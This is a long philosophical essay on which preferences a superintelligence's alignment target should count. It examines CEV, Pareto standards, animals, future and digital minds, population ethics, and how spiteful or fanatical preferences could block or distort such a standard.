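Yudkowsky restricts CEV to humans who are now alive. His Arbital article *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives several reasons for leaving out other mammals. People could be wrong to think that mammals matter morally, and if they are right, their own extrapolated preferences will protect the animals anyway. Mammals might also have very strange extrapolated preferences. Yudkowsky imagines them voting to become god-emperors who rule over other, suffering animals.

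He admitted that both reasons would equally allow the people who fund and build an AI to leave out the rest of humanity. In his view, cooperation separates humans from other mammals. Living humans may sponsor the project, allow it to go ahead, or get angry at people who seem to be taking over the world, while other mammals do none of these things. "Everyone alive" is also a Schelling point, an option that people can settle on without much negotiation because it stands out. This fits Davidad's practical reason for his standard, that the people involved need to be able to work together openly.

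A baby can't sponsor or obstruct an AI project, and neither can a tribe that has never heard of AI. Yudkowsky still includes them because ignoring them would be unkind, they will live in the future that the AI shapes, their relatives might take offence, and including them keeps the boundary simple. He leaves out the dead, who can't complain. His case for including babies and the tribe relies heavily on kindness, and it is hard to see why kindness should stop at our own species.

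Cooperation is also a weak argument for treating humans equally. A commenter under the Arbital article pointed out that if the aim is to avoid conflict, the natural approach is to give each person just enough influence that they have no reason to defect. Researchers, investors and regulators would then get far more influence than most people. A Pareto test avoids part of this problem because everyone's veto counts equally, Cara's as much as an investor's. Unequal influence becomes an issue again when people bargain over which admissible plan to choose.

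Animals that aren't members can still get some protection from humans who are. If Ben cares so much about hens that he prefers the baseline to Plan M, the plan fails. Yudkowsky expected that a small group with strong feelings would also be enough to protect animals under CEV, since few people would gain much from hurting them once a superintelligence could provide everything else. But a human veto can also work against animals. If Ann values cheap eggs and a plan to free the hens would leave her worse off, she can block it.

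### Moret's case for counting every sentient being

In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Adrià Moret asks readers to imagine a CEV that extrapolates only the preferences of the AI company's chief executive, or only those of men. After enough reflection, the men might turn out to care about women as much as about themselves. We would still reject the proposal, because women's interests would count only as far as men happened to care about them. Animals are in the same position under a CEV restricted to humans. Moret instead proposes extrapolating the preferences of every being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient, meaning able to have good or bad experiences.

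He thinks animals are in more danger than the women in his example would be. People tend to care most about those who resemble them, and factory farms already cause immense suffering for the small benefit of taste. If men had treated women as farms treat hens, we would be much less confident that men would do the right thing after reflection. This seems right to me as a point about evidence, and it is the best answer to Yudkowsky's claim that reflection would correct the mistake.

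One worry about including predators is that their desire to hunt might give the AI violent goals. Moret replied that their victims' desire to avoid suffering would be far stronger and would count extremely heavily against those goals. That reply is harder to use here because the Pareto criterion doesn't weigh desires against each other. A plan that saves an antelope but leaves a lion hungry fails the criterion, so the AI would have to feed the lion some other way.

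A Pareto test that includes shrimp also protects humans, because it forbids sacrificing either for the other. *Moral Alignment*, a forum post proposing that AI should be a positive force for all sentient beings, drew the objection that an AI might care about shrimp so much that it eliminated humanity. Another commenter replied that killing people who want to live isn't positive for all beings, even if somebody thinks it's positive on balance.

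A standard doesn't have to give animals the same role as humans. Davidad wanted plans to satisfy both people's own standards and a measure of well-being. Animals could be included only in the well-being measure, so the AI would check whether a plan makes hens suffer more, but wouldn't have to work out what a hen would want if it were far more intelligent. That would avoid Yudkowsky's god-emperors while addressing much of Moret's concern.

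Moret himself was unsure whether anyone should try to implement his proposal. An AI that values digital minds might create huge numbers of them and then fail to notice that they are suffering. Pushing to include animals when powerful people want a human-only target might also provoke a backlash that leaves animals worse off.

Including hens in a Pareto test would also give them only limited protection. Their baseline is −2, so a plan that keeps every hen at −2 passes. Commercial hens rarely live more than two years, so before long every hen on Ann's farm will have hatched after the AI was launched. It isn't clear that those later hens have a baseline at all, and the same is true of people born after the launch.

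### People who don't exist in the baseline

Ann exists because one particular sperm met one particular egg. If her parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. Powerful AI would change when people work, where they travel and whom they meet, so it would change nearly every conception. At today's rate of about 130 million births a year, about five billion people would be born in the first forty years after a launch, and almost none of them would exist in a world without superintelligence.

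Derek Parfit showed that ethics runs into trouble when our choices affect who will exist. In one of his examples, a community uses up its resources, and people a few centuries later have worse lives as a result. But if the community had conserved, different people would have lived. *The Nonidentity Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that conserving brings a different, better-off group into existence rather than making any particular future person better off. The judgment that depletion is wrong therefore conflicts with the intuition that an act can be wrong only if it is bad for someone, which also underlies the Pareto criterion.

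| | Ann, Ben, Cara | People born later |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4, 4, 2 | Dina, Emil and Farah, at 8 each |
| Plan P | 7, 7, 5 | Gus, Hana and Ivo, at 1 each |
| Plan Q | 6, 6, 4 | Jonas, Kim and Lena, at 12 each |

Plan P passes. Ann, Ben and Cara each gain three points. Gus, Hana and Ivo have poor lives, but they aren't worse off than in the baseline, where they don't exist. Plan P would pass even if their lives were so bad that they wished they had never been born. Plan Q passes too, but it isn't a Pareto improvement on Plan P, because the three people alive today would each have one point less than under Plan P. Unless Ann, Ben and Cara care about later generations, they have every reason to choose Plan P.

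If we try to fix this by giving people who don't exist a level of 0, the standard prohibits almost everything. Gus then gains a point from Plan P, but Dina, Emil and Farah lose eight points each by never existing, so the plan fails. Plan Q fails for the same reason, as does any plan that prevents even one good life from beginning. Yet without this convention, the standard leaves out nearly everyone who will be alive a century from now.

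*Energy policy and the further future* (Parfit, 1983) proposed a better repair, which is to compare the people who live with the people who could have lived in their place. We rank each group from worst off to best off and compare them position by position. Plan P fails because Gus, at 1, does worse than Dina, at 8. Plan Q passes because Jonas, at 12, does better than Dina. I think a standard for AI needs something like this, but it gives up much of what made the Pareto criterion attractive. It requires comparing Gus's level with Dina's, and it no longer rests on anyone's consent or complaint, since Dina will never exist to complain.

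Some philosophers instead trace the non-identity problem to a mistake about probabilities. Before anyone chooses a policy, Gus's chance of being born is tiny under any of them. Suppose it is one in a billion both under a policy that gives later people a welfare of 1 and under one that gives them 12. If not existing counts as 0, the better policy is worth twelve times as much to him in expectation. Every possible person can then prefer the better policy in advance. But this argument treats countless merely possible people as having interests, and once Gus exists, it is still true that he would almost certainly not have existed under the other policy.

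Others say depleting resources is wrong because of the attitudes or intentions of those who do it. That may be the right way to judge a careless community, but it doesn't help an AI designer rank two plans. A simpler safeguard is a floor, a minimum level of welfare for everyone the plan brings into existence. A floor of 0 would rule out only miserable lives, while a floor of 8, the level forecast for later people in the baseline, would also rule out Plan P.

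### Adding people with modest lives

Matching people by position works only if the two groups are the same size, but powerful AI could also change how many people live. Parfit (1982), in *Future generations*, distinguished choices that affect who will exist from choices that affect how many will, and his mere addition paradox is about the second kind.

| | Original ten | Ten more people | Total | Average |
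|---|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 8 each | Don't exist | 80 | 8 |
| World 2 | 8 each | 1 each | 90 | 4.5 |
| World 3 | 5 each | 5 each | 100 | 5 |

World 2 doesn't seem worse than World 1, because it contains the same ten people at the same level, plus ten others whose lives are worth living. World 3 seems better than World 2, because it has higher total and average welfare and no inequality. So World 3 seems at least as good as World 1, even though everyone in it is worse off than everyone in World 1.

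The argument can continue by adding 20 people at 1 to World 3, then leveling out to 40 people at 3.1. The next round adds 40 more at 1, then levels out to 80 people at 2.1. The total rises each time, and with additions at ever lower levels the argument ends with an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. Parfit gave the name "the repugnant conclusion" to the claim that such a world would be better than a small, flourishing one.

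The Pareto criterion gives the following verdicts, assuming that all the choices take place before the ten extra people are born.

| Change | Original ten | Ten more people | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 to World 2 | No change | Come to exist at 1 | Nobody loses, but it's unclear whether anyone gains |
| World 2 to World 3 | Lose 3 each | Gain 4 each | Fails |
| World 3 to World 2 | Gain 3 each | Lose 4 each | Fails |
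| World 1 to World 3 | Lose 3 each | Come to exist at 5 | Fails |
| World 3 to World 1 | Gain 3 each | Never exist | Passes if only people who exist in both worlds count |

The criterion can't be applied to mere addition until somebody decides whether coming into existence with a good life makes a person better off. It does block the argument towards the repugnant conclusion at World 3, because levelling out lowers each of the original ten by three points. But it would block any redistribution for the same reason, so it also rules out raising the ten people at 1 by taking from the original ten. If adding the newcomers raised the original ten from 8 to 8.1, perhaps because the newcomers worked for them, the change would be a clear Pareto improvement.

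The last row of the table creates a loophole. Suppose World 3 is the baseline and an AI revises its plan twice. It first cancels the ten extra births, which raises the original ten people to 8. It then treats this as the new baseline and restores the same ten births at level 1, with the original ten at 8.1. Both revisions pass, but together they lower the ten extra people from 5 to 1, and a direct change from World 3 to that outcome would fail. The AI should therefore compare every revision with the original baseline as well as with its latest plan.

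Theories of population ethics rank the worlds that the criterion can't, and each has a cost:

- Adding up everyone's well-being favours World 3 and leads to the repugnant conclusion.
- Taking the average favours World 1, but it also implies that adding ten people at −5 to a world of ten people at −10 is an improvement, because the average rises to −7.5.
- A critical-level theory counts a new life as good only above some threshold. With a threshold of 3, the scores are 50, 30 and 40, so World 1 wins. But adding one person at −5 then costs 8 points and adding five people at 1 costs 10, which makes creating one miserable person better than creating five people with lives worth living.
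- A person-affecting theory says that nobody benefits from being created, so there is no reason to add the ten people. Without a further rule, it also gives no reason to avoid creating people who will suffer.

Parfit (2017), in *Future people, the non-identity problem, and person-affecting principles*, suggested judging outcomes by both the total benefit and the benefit to each person. He counted a good life as a benefit even to someone who would otherwise never have existed. For later generations, Plan Q is better than Plan P on both measures, giving 12 points each for a total of 36, compared with 1 point each for a total of 3. World 3 has a higher total than World 1 but gives each person less, so choosing between them requires deciding how much each measure matters. Parfit avoided the repugnant conclusion by giving large benefits to individuals more weight than small benefits spread over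 a vast population. *Nonidentity problem*, an encyclopedia article, notes that other philosophers think almost every credible theory implies some version of that conclusion. We can't wait for philosophers to agree before setting a standard for AI, which is another reason to begin with a floor.

### Digital minds as new members

These problems become more urgent if companies can manufacture new members of the population. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, considered machine minds whose interests would matter in their own right. Software is easy to copy, so such minds could outnumber humans within a fraction of a human lifetime. They might also need very little energy. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. Engineers could also give them preferences that are trivial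 to satisfy, such as a wish that there be at least fourteen stars.

Nobody knows how likely this is. *Digital Minds*, a later survey of research questions, says it is highly uncertain whether the kinds of system that produce consciousness will have any commercial value. But if companies do have an incentive to build conscious systems, the survey says, the number of these systems could grow very rapidly unless something limits it.

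One objection in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* is that Shulman and Bostrom conflate a single mind that benefits more than any human could with a crowd of minds that collectively outweigh humans. The Pareto criterion handles the single mind well because it doesn't compare the size of people's gains, so a mind's capacity for extraordinary bliss gives it no claim to Cara's share. A crowd can't simply outvote Cara either, because she keeps her veto.

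Someone can still dominate the bargain by creating many others who want the same outcome. In the lottery from the first section, Ann, Ben and Cara each had a one-in-three chance of choosing among the admissible plans. If Ann makes 97 digital minds that all want her favourite, Plan D, and each gets a ticket, she and the digital minds will hold 98 of the 100 tickets.

| | Ann | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
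| Baseline | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Lottery with 3 tickets | 13 | 9 | 7 |
| Lottery with 100 tickets | 18.82 | 6.09 | 4.09 |
| Plan G, the earlier agreement | 15 | 11 | 9 |

Ben and Cara stay above the baseline, but Ann takes almost all the gains. She also no longer has a reason to accept Plan G, because the lottery is now worth more to her. Ben and Cara could respond by making copies of their own, and the result would depend on who could afford the most hardware. New minds would also bring new vetoes, so anyone who wanted to stop a plan could build a mind that objects to it.

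Weighting minds differently doesn't remove the difficulty. Shulman and Bostrom noted that methods which give every set of preferences an equal say might give a digital thermostat as much weight as a psychologically complex mind. Weights based on bargaining power would stop minds that need few resources and are easily satisfied from dominating, but would come "perilously close" to the principle that might makes right.

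Moret proposed instead that an AI serve only those who exist at the time of each decision, with new minds joining once they exist. If it tried to satisfy everyone who would exist after it acted, it could score highly by creating vast numbers of minds that are easy to please. Under Moret's rule, the existing members would know that newcomers will join, so they would avoid creating a crowd that takes control. This works if the members decide together, but not if Ann can make minds on her own, because she gains from the copies while Ben and Cara lose.

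Moret also expected his rule to relieve any new mind that suffers, because the mind's desire to stop suffering would count from the moment it exists. A Pareto test that takes each new situation as its baseline could instead allow the suffering to continue. If Ann profits from the suffering mind's work, she could veto a plan to relieve it, because the plan would leave her worse off unless somebody compensated her.

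Leaving out digital minds would be simpler, but it would repeat the mistake Moret described of counting only humans, possibly on a far larger scale. Shulman and Bostrom warned that ignoring digital minds' interests could be a moral catastrophe, and that respecting those interests naively could be a disaster for humanity. Whether we should create such minds at all depends partly on the dispute about mere addition. According to the *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'*, we probably should if adding happy beings makes the world better.

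A workable rule would probably separate protection from bargaining power. A new mind has no baseline of its own, so the rule would require its life to be above some floor from the start. This would also stop anyone from creating a mind below the floor and then claiming compensation for improving its life. Copies would share one lottery ticket with whoever made them, so nobody could gain bargaining power by making more. This would disadvantage a digital mind whose interests differ greatly from its maker's, and a fair rule might eventually give it a ticket of its own. But if copies get their own tickets before copying is limited, it may be too late to set any limits.

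### Infinite populations

The universe may contain infinitely many people. If it does, the Pareto criterion conflicts with impartiality, the idea that it doesn't matter who occupies which position. Suppose the people are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and that everyone with an odd number has a good life and everyone with an even number has a bad one. If person 2 then gets a good life too, one person gains and nobody loses, so the change is a Pareto improvement. But there are still infinitely many good lives and infinitely many bad ones. By relabelling the people, one can match every good life in the new world with a good life in the old one, and every bad life with a bad one, leaving nobody over. Impartiality then implies that the two worlds are equally good. In her thesis *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics* (2018), the philosopher Amanda Askell defended the Pareto principle and showed that,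 combined with a few other plausible assumptions, it implies that a great many infinite worlds can't be ranked against each other.

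## Deciding what counts as better off when some people want others to lose

Suppose Cara has a painful illness, and a new drug would cure it without taking anything from anyone else. Ben thinks Cara is a heretic who ought to suffer. He will never meet her again or hear about the cure. Whether curing her is a Pareto improvement depends on what "worse off" means.

Under an own-lights standard, a person is better off if she prefers the outcome, whatever her reasons. Ben prefers the world in which Cara suffers, so the cure makes him worse off and is not a Pareto improvement. Under a well-being standard, a person is better off if her own life goes better, whatever she wants for others. The cure is a Pareto improvement by this standard because it leaves Ben's own life unchanged.

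Cederborg used a case like this against Davidad's proposal. He wrote that if somebody wants a heretic to suffer, then even relieving the heretic's excruciating pain, with no other effect on anyone, isn't a fair Pareto improvement. The objection is strong, but it applies only to the own-lights standard, and Davidad's proposal also uses the well-being standard.

Economists rarely run into this problem because they tacitly ignore people like Ben. Cederborg imagined an economist, Erik, who claims that his new policy is a Pareto improvement. Someone points out that the policy would help heretics, which is bad for people who want heretics to burn in hell. Erik would probably answer that satisfying such people isn't the job of economic policy. That answer works in ordinary political debate, where hardly anyone opposes a tax reform on such grounds, but not for an AI that gives every person a veto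 based on what they really want.

### What each standard has going for it

The own-lights standard doesn't require anyone to decide what makes a life good. If Ann would rather run a difficult farm than live in a comfortable flat, the farm is better for her. This standard also preserves the Pareto criterion's link with consent.

But getting what you want isn't always good for you. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagined meeting a stranger with a serious disease and strongly hoping that she recovers. Years later, after he has forgotten her, she does. It is hard to believe that her recovery makes his life go better. If so, it is equally hard to believe that Cara's recovery makes Ben's life go worse.

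A well-being standard needs a theory of what makes a life good. The theory might count only how people feel, only their desires about their own lives, or a list of goods such as health and friendship. People disagree about these theories, and whoever chooses one gains a lot of power over everyone else.

Hostility can also affect well-being indirectly. Suppose Ben does hear about the cure and becomes so angry that his level drops from 6 to 5. If well-being includes how people feel, the cure is not a Pareto improvement unless the AI gives Ben something else worth at least a point. This is still much better for Cara than the own-lights standard, because Ben's claim is limited to the distress he feels, which may be far weaker than his wish that she suffer.

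### Paying a fanatic in cake

Martin Randall, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, doubted that hostility would rule out every improvement (*All of Martin Randall's Comments + Replies*). In his example, nine heretics and one fanatic each have one cake, and a button can make up to twenty more, one per press. The heretics want cake and don't want to be tortured. The fanatic wants cake too, but each cake that goes to a heretic bothers him as much as a cake of his own pleases him.

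| Division of the 20 new cakes | Change for the fanatic, by his own lights | Change for each heretic | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 for everyone | 2 − 18 = −16 | +2 | Fails |
| 11 for the fanatic, 1 for each heretic | 11 − 9 = +2 | +1 | Passes |

So a Pareto improvement exists, though Randall admitted it isn't especially fair. The fanatic gets more than half the cakes because he resents the others having any.

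To see how much his resentment is worth, let h be his hostility, meaning the number of his own cakes he would give up to stop the heretics from getting one. In the table, h is 1. If the fanatic gets x of the 20 cakes, the heretics get 20 − x, and he is no worse off if

x − h(20 − x) ≥ 0, which means x ≥ 20h / (1 + h).

| Hostility h | Fewest cakes the fanatic will accept | Left for each heretic |
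|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.2 |
| 1/2 | 6.7 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.4 |
| 9 | 18 | 0.2 |

The more the fanatic hates the heretics, the more cake he gets. This gives people a reason to exaggerate their hostility. An AI that could read preferences accurately would catch someone who was pretending, but it would still reward anyone who had made himself hate more.

Kindness has the opposite effect. Suppose Ann values a cake for somebody else half as much as a cake for herself. By her own lights, she is no worse off if she loses her only cake and the others gain two between them. So the own-lights standard doesn't protect the one cake Ann already has, although it guarantees ten new cakes to a fanatic with a hostility of 1.

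Randall's example also includes a button that produces torture. Davidad's baseline rules out a plan that only hurts heretics, but a plan can combine torture with compensation.

Suppose one unit of torture is as bad for a heretic as losing one cake, and the fanatic values that unit of torture as much as three cakes of his own. If everyone gets two new cakes and each heretic also gets one unit of torture, the fanatic's change is 2 − 18 + 27 = +11, and each heretic's is 2 − 1 = +1. The heretics are as well off as when they got one cake each and no torture, and the fanatic is nine points better off. An AI searching for Pareto-optimal plans would therefore prefer the plan with torture.

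This assumes that some amount of cake can make up for being tortured. If the heretics would refuse any amount, the plan fails. But people who start with very little may accept terrible things in exchange for something they badly need, and such an offer would pass a Pareto test.

### When everyone is a little hostile

Only one person in the cake example is hostile. Randall suggested more generally that Pareto improvements will exist as long as the possible gains from an agreement outweigh people's desire to reduce each other's utility, though he said he couldn't state this formally. We can make the idea precise by extending the cake model. The two results below aren't from his discussion with Cederborg and take only a few lines of algebra to derive.

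Suppose Ann gets *x* new cakes and Ben gets *y*. Each cake for Ben bothers Ann as much as losing *a* cakes of her own, and each cake for Ann bothers Ben as much as losing *b* cakes of his. Ann is no worse off if *x* ≥ *ay*, and Ben is no worse off if *y* ≥ *bx*. Together these give *x* ≥ *abx*. If *ab* is greater than 1, any new cakes leave at least one of them worse off. If *ab* is exactly 1, the best they can do without either losing is break even. They can both gain only if *ab* is less than 1.

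| Ann's hostility a | Ben's hostility b | ab | Division of 20 cakes | Change for Ann | Change for Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 14 and 6 | 14 − 12 = +2 | 6 − 5.6 = +0.4 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 14 and 6 | 14 − 12 = +2 | 6 − 8.4 = −2.4 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 12 and 8 | 12 − 16 = −4 | 8 − 7.2 = +0.8 |

Ann can be very hostile and still share gains with Ben if he doesn't mind her gains much. But once ab is above 1, making more cake doesn't help. With 20,000 cakes instead of 20, every change in the table would be a thousand times larger, but no loss would become a gain. Drexler's argument from abundance therefore doesn't work for this kind of hostility. It could still work if resentment has a limit, for instance if Ben stops caring about Ann's cakes after her first hundred.

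Now suppose there are n people, and each of them dislikes every other person's gain at the same rate h. They share out a total of S new cakes. If we add up everyone's changes, each cake counts once in favour, for the person who gets it, and h times against for each of the other n − 1 people. The sum is

S × (1 − h(n − 1)).

If h is greater than 1/(n − 1), this sum is negative, so at least one person is worse off however they divide the cakes.

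For three people, the limit on hostility is 1/2. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara each have a hostility of 0.6. If each of them gets ten cakes, each one's change is 10 − 0.6 × 20 = −2, so all three are worse off by their own standards. If the AI instead destroys one cake belonging to each of them, each one's change is −1 + 0.6 × 2 = +0.2, so destroying the cakes counts as a Pareto improvement.

With eight billion people, the limit falls to about one eight-billionth. That shouldn't worry anyone much, because it assumes that everybody resents everybody else and that these resentments add up without end. Most people probably don't mind when a stranger on another continent does well, and some are pleased. More realistically, each person resents the gains of k others, such as neighbours or rivals, and k others resent hers. The same calculation then gives a limit of 1/k. With 50 rivals each, a hostility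 above 2% would rule out every way of sharing new goods among them.

*Other-Regarding Preferences in General Equilibrium* (Martin Dufwenberg and colleagues, 2011) uses the same condition in studying markets where people care about what others consume. A standard theorem is that trade can produce any efficient outcome if people start with the right distribution of wealth. This still holds in the paper's model as long as there is always some way to divide extra resources that makes everybody better off. The condition fails for Ann, Ben and Cara when their hostility is 0.6.

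Randall also thought that Pareto improvements probably exist, because the world's fanatics and heretics already trade with each other. But Dufwenberg and colleagues showed that, if people's choices for themselves don't depend on what others have, they behave in a competitive market just as selfish people would, so you can't tell from their purchases how they feel about others. A baker who hates heretics may still sell them bread, because refusing would cost him money and they could buy it next door. He might behave very differently if an AI asked him whether heretics should have bread at all.

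### An altruist and a punisher

Hostility can also badly harm people outside the group whose preferences count. Cederborg considered a population of two people, Bob and Dave. Bob thinks half of humanity are heretics and insists that they be punished. Dave is an altruist who wants people to have the best lives possible on average.

Suppose everyone would be at 4 without superintelligence.

| | Non-heretics | Heretics | Average | Dave | Bob |
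|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4 | 4 | 4 | – | – |
| Plan R | 10 | 10 | 10 | Better | Worse: no punishment |
| Plan S | 14 | −4 | 5 | Better | Better |
| Plan T | 60 | −50 | 5 | Better | Better |
| Plan U | 1,000 | −990 | 5 | Better | Better |

Plan R has the highest average and puts everyone well above the baseline, but Bob blocks it. The plans that both men accept make half of humanity very happy and the other half miserable. More abundance makes this worse, because the better the AI can make the lives of non-heretics, the more suffering it can impose on heretics while keeping the average above 4.

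Cederborg pointed out that a bad baseline increases the danger. If everybody would be at −10 without superintelligence, a plan that puts non-heretics at 60 and heretics at −78 gives an average of −9, which is an improvement for Dave.

One could object that Dave isn't much of an altruist if he accepts Plan T, since many people who care about others would give extra weight to whoever is worst off and reject it. But Bob still won't accept a plan without punishment, so if Dave demanded more, the only effect might be that they reach no agreement instead of a terrible one.

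Cederborg concluded that this kind of test gives people like Bob much more power over the future than people like Dave, and the example supports him. Bob gets the punishment he wants because he is harder to please. Dave wanted good lives for everyone and has to settle for an average that is one point above the baseline.

The heretics lose so much because they aren't counted as part of the population. If they were, Plans S, T and U would all fail under both the own-lights standard and the well-being standard. Plan R would still fail, because Bob would still have his veto.

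### What happens if a plan has to meet both standards

Davidad's proposal requires both tests, and the table applies them to cases from this section and to the father who gives up his comfort for his children.

| Change | Own-lights standard | Well-being standard | Meets both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curing Cara, when Ben wants her to suffer | Fails | Passes | No |
| Two new cakes for everyone | Fails | Passes | No |
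| 11 cakes for the fanatic, 1 for each heretic | Passes | Passes | Yes |
| Two cakes for everyone and one unit of torture for each heretic | Passes | Passes | Yes |
| Taking a cake from each of three hostile people | Passes | Fails | No |
| Moving Ann from her farm to a comfortable flat against her will | Fails | Passes | No |
| The father's sacrifice | Passes | Fails | No |

Requiring both standards helps because the well-being standard stops an AI from destroying everybody's cakes just because people enjoy each other's losses, and the own-lights standard stops it from forcing Ann into a life that scores well on somebody else's measure.

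However, a plan that fails the first test still fails when a second is added, so the "depersonalised" half of Davidad's standard doesn't solve the problem of hostile preferences. Ben can still block Cara's cure, and the fanatic can still block an equal split, though the well-being standard alone would have allowed both.

The two plans that reward the fanatic for his hostility are among those that meet both standards. His own life goes better in each because he gets more cake. The plan with torture passes the well-being test because two extra cakes outweigh the pain. To exclude it, the designers would need a measure of well-being on which cake can't compensate for torture, or a separate limit on how much anyone may suffer.

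Requiring both standards also rules out some kinds of generosity. The father would happily accept a plan that makes him slightly poorer and his children much healthier, but the AI has to reject it. It also has to reject plans in which millions of rich people might willingly lose a little so that poor people can gain a lot. This matters less if people can still give things away after the plan takes effect, since the test restricts only the AI. The problem is more serious if the sacrifice has to be part of the plan, for example if the AI can develop a treatment for the children only by delaying one for their father.

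A possible compromise is to let people waive the protection of their own well-being. The father could then agree to his sacrifice, but nobody else could agree to it for him. Ann could still pressure Cara into signing a waiver, so the designers would also need to protect people from threats.

### How many people want others to suffer

Hostile preferences are a problem for the own-lights standard even if they are extremely rare, because one hostile person is enough to block a plan. How common they are still affects how often plans would be blocked and how many people would have to be compensated.

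According to figures Randall quoted, more than 16% of people endorse inflicting suffering on certain others, even if it meant going to hell with them. Over 20% would take a punch to make sure somebody they dislike gets two.

The statement about punches comes from the Spitefulness Scale, a questionnaire that the psychologist David Marcus and colleagues published in 2014. They developed it with 946 college students and then tested it on 297 adults from across the United States. It is meant to compare how spiteful people are, so agreement with one item is weak evidence about what share of humanity would act on it. Randall's figures for "people" in general are better read as a sign that such wishes aren't rare.

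The wording is still useful because it implies a minimum level of hostility. If all punches hurt equally, someone who would take one punch to inflict two on another person has a hostility of at least 1/2 towards them. If two people feel this way about each other, the product of their hostilities, ab, is at least 0.25. When ab is close to 0.25, they can still share new goods in a way that benefits both. Three people whose hostility towards each other is slightly above 1/2 can't, because 1/2 is the limit for three people.

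The statement about hell is harder to interpret. If respondents meant it literally, agreeing with it would amount to an absolute objection, one that no compensation can outweigh, because no benefit could be worth an eternity in hell. It seems more likely that many were just expressing anger at someone.

It is also unclear whether such questionnaires measure a wish for suffering. *Understanding Sadism* (Buhler, 2025) defines sadism as an intrinsic preference for more suffering, including suffering the person considers deserved. This definition covers people who take no pleasure in suffering but think it fair, so it is close to what "hostile preference" means here.

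By that definition, some items on existing scales are weak evidence. Someone who agrees that "watching a fist-fight excites me" may only enjoy the spectacle. Someone who has humiliated others "to keep them in line" may want obedience and have no interest in their suffering. Buhler considered statements such as "I enjoy seeing people hurt" much better evidence, and noted that a substantial number of respondents in various surveys agreed with such statements.

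Behaviour gives some support to what people say on questionnaires. The Association for Psychological Science's *Everyday Sadists Take Pleasure In Others' Pain* describes two studies led by the psychologist Erin Buckels. People who scored high on a measure of sadism seemed to enjoy hurting others and were willing to put in extra effort to make someone suffer. This willingness to give something up to harm others is what h measures.

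PsyPost's *new psychology study shows how a dark trait predicts a disturbing kind* reports on later research that found sadism to varying degrees across the general population. The people most likely to enjoy cruelty scored high on psychopathy, especially emotional coldness. But these studies mostly concern pleasure in hurting people, and Ben may instead be a conscientious man who believes that justice requires Cara to suffer.

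Experiments on revenge are more relevant to people like Ben. Buhler cites findings that people take revenge in economic games even when they know they will never meet the other player again, and that they set the severity of a punishment more to fit the offence than to prevent future harm. Both findings suggest that many people want wrongdoers to suffer for its own sake. If they wanted only deterrence, a superintelligence that could prevent crime some other way would remove their reason for punishing anyone.

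In a more recent survey, Clare Harris and her co-authors asked people in several countries whether they would create a system that makes people who deserve it feel unbearable pain forever, and whether we should create hell if it didn't exist. About 16% to 19% of Chinese respondents consistently endorsed such statements, compared with about 10% to 14% of Americans.

The researchers used a fairly strict definition of "consistently". In their main analysis, a respondent had to agree that we should create hell, choose "forever" from eleven possible durations, and say that at least 1% of people deserve it. Random clicking can't easily explain the results, because somebody clicking at random would choose "forever" only about 9% of the time and would still have to meet the other two conditions. But "forever" was the last option on the list, so people who habitually click on the last option could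 have inflated the results.

Careless answers can matter a lot in a survey like this. The researchers kept 1,084 of 2,980 participants after removing those who failed attention checks, admitted to answering dishonestly or gave inconsistent answers. Before this filtering, a quarter of the Chinese sample appeared to believe that at least 58% of humanity deserves unbearable pain forever. Afterwards, a quarter still put the figure at 10% or more. The strict measure was more reliable, and its results were similar when the researchers put the excluded participants back in.

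Even so, the researchers warn that online surveys are notoriously unreliable, particularly on such abstract questions. Respondents also face no consequences for endorsing hell on a form. One reader suggested having a chatbot interview the people who consistently endorsed eternal punishment and gently argue with them, to see how firmly they hold the view. That would be valuable for a standard based on extrapolated preferences, which depends on what people would want after reflection, something none of these surveys measures.

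It also matters whom respondents have in mind. Someone who thinks "deserving people" should suffer may be thinking of a few mass murderers and have nothing against Cara. If he would tolerate the murderers going unpunished, the AI could satisfy him by leaving them at their baseline and improving everybody else's life. Someone who thinks a tenth of humanity deserves to suffer would require the AI to leave out 800 million people, or to compensate him for each one it helps. If different people hate different groups, then for each group the AI has to either leave it out or compensate the people who hate it.

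## Testing whether any outcome passes among billions of people

The fanatic in the cake example would put up with the heretics having some cake as long as he got enough himself. Cederborg's argument that no outcome passes is about absolute objections, which no benefit to the objector can outweigh.

### Gregg and Jeff

Cederborg called his two fanatics Gregg and Jeff. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

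1. The test covers every human being, including Gregg and Jeff.
2. A person is worse off if she prefers the baseline, whatever her reasons.
3. Gregg prefers the baseline to any outcome that improves the life of someone he considers a heretic, and nothing he could get in return would change his mind. Jeff feels the same about the people he considers heretics.
4. Every human being is a heretic in the eyes of Gregg, Jeff or both.
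5. Any outcome that improves anyone's life therefore makes Gregg or Jeff worse off, so it isn't a Pareto improvement.

An AI that helped only Gregg would fail the test too, because Jeff considers Gregg a heretic. But Gregg alone couldn't rule out every plan. As the fanatic in the cake example becomes more hostile, he ends up demanding all twenty cakes, and without Jeff, a plan that gave them to him would still pass because the heretics wouldn't lose anything.

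The fourth premise is probably the easiest to satisfy, though it sounds far-fetched. Suppose Gregg's and Jeff's religions each teach that everyone outside the faith is a heretic. If nobody belongs to both, everyone is a heretic according to at least one of them.

The first three premises are more demanding. If Gregg and Jeff would each accept some form of compensation, the AI might be able to provide it, although two people can resent each other's gains so much that no division of new goods satisfies both. If the population excluded them, their views wouldn't count, and if they had only a vote, everyone else could outvote them. A Pareto test that covers all of humanity and judges each person's outcome by that person's own standards gives both men a veto.

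The argument has a small gap. Ann might want a distant forest to survive, and saving it would make her better off by her own standards without improving her life. If Gregg and Jeff object only when heretics' lives get better, a plan that only saved the forest could pass. Cederborg could close the gap by supposing that Gregg and Jeff also object to heretics getting what they want. Even without that assumption, a superintelligence limited to such plans wouldn't be much use to anyone.

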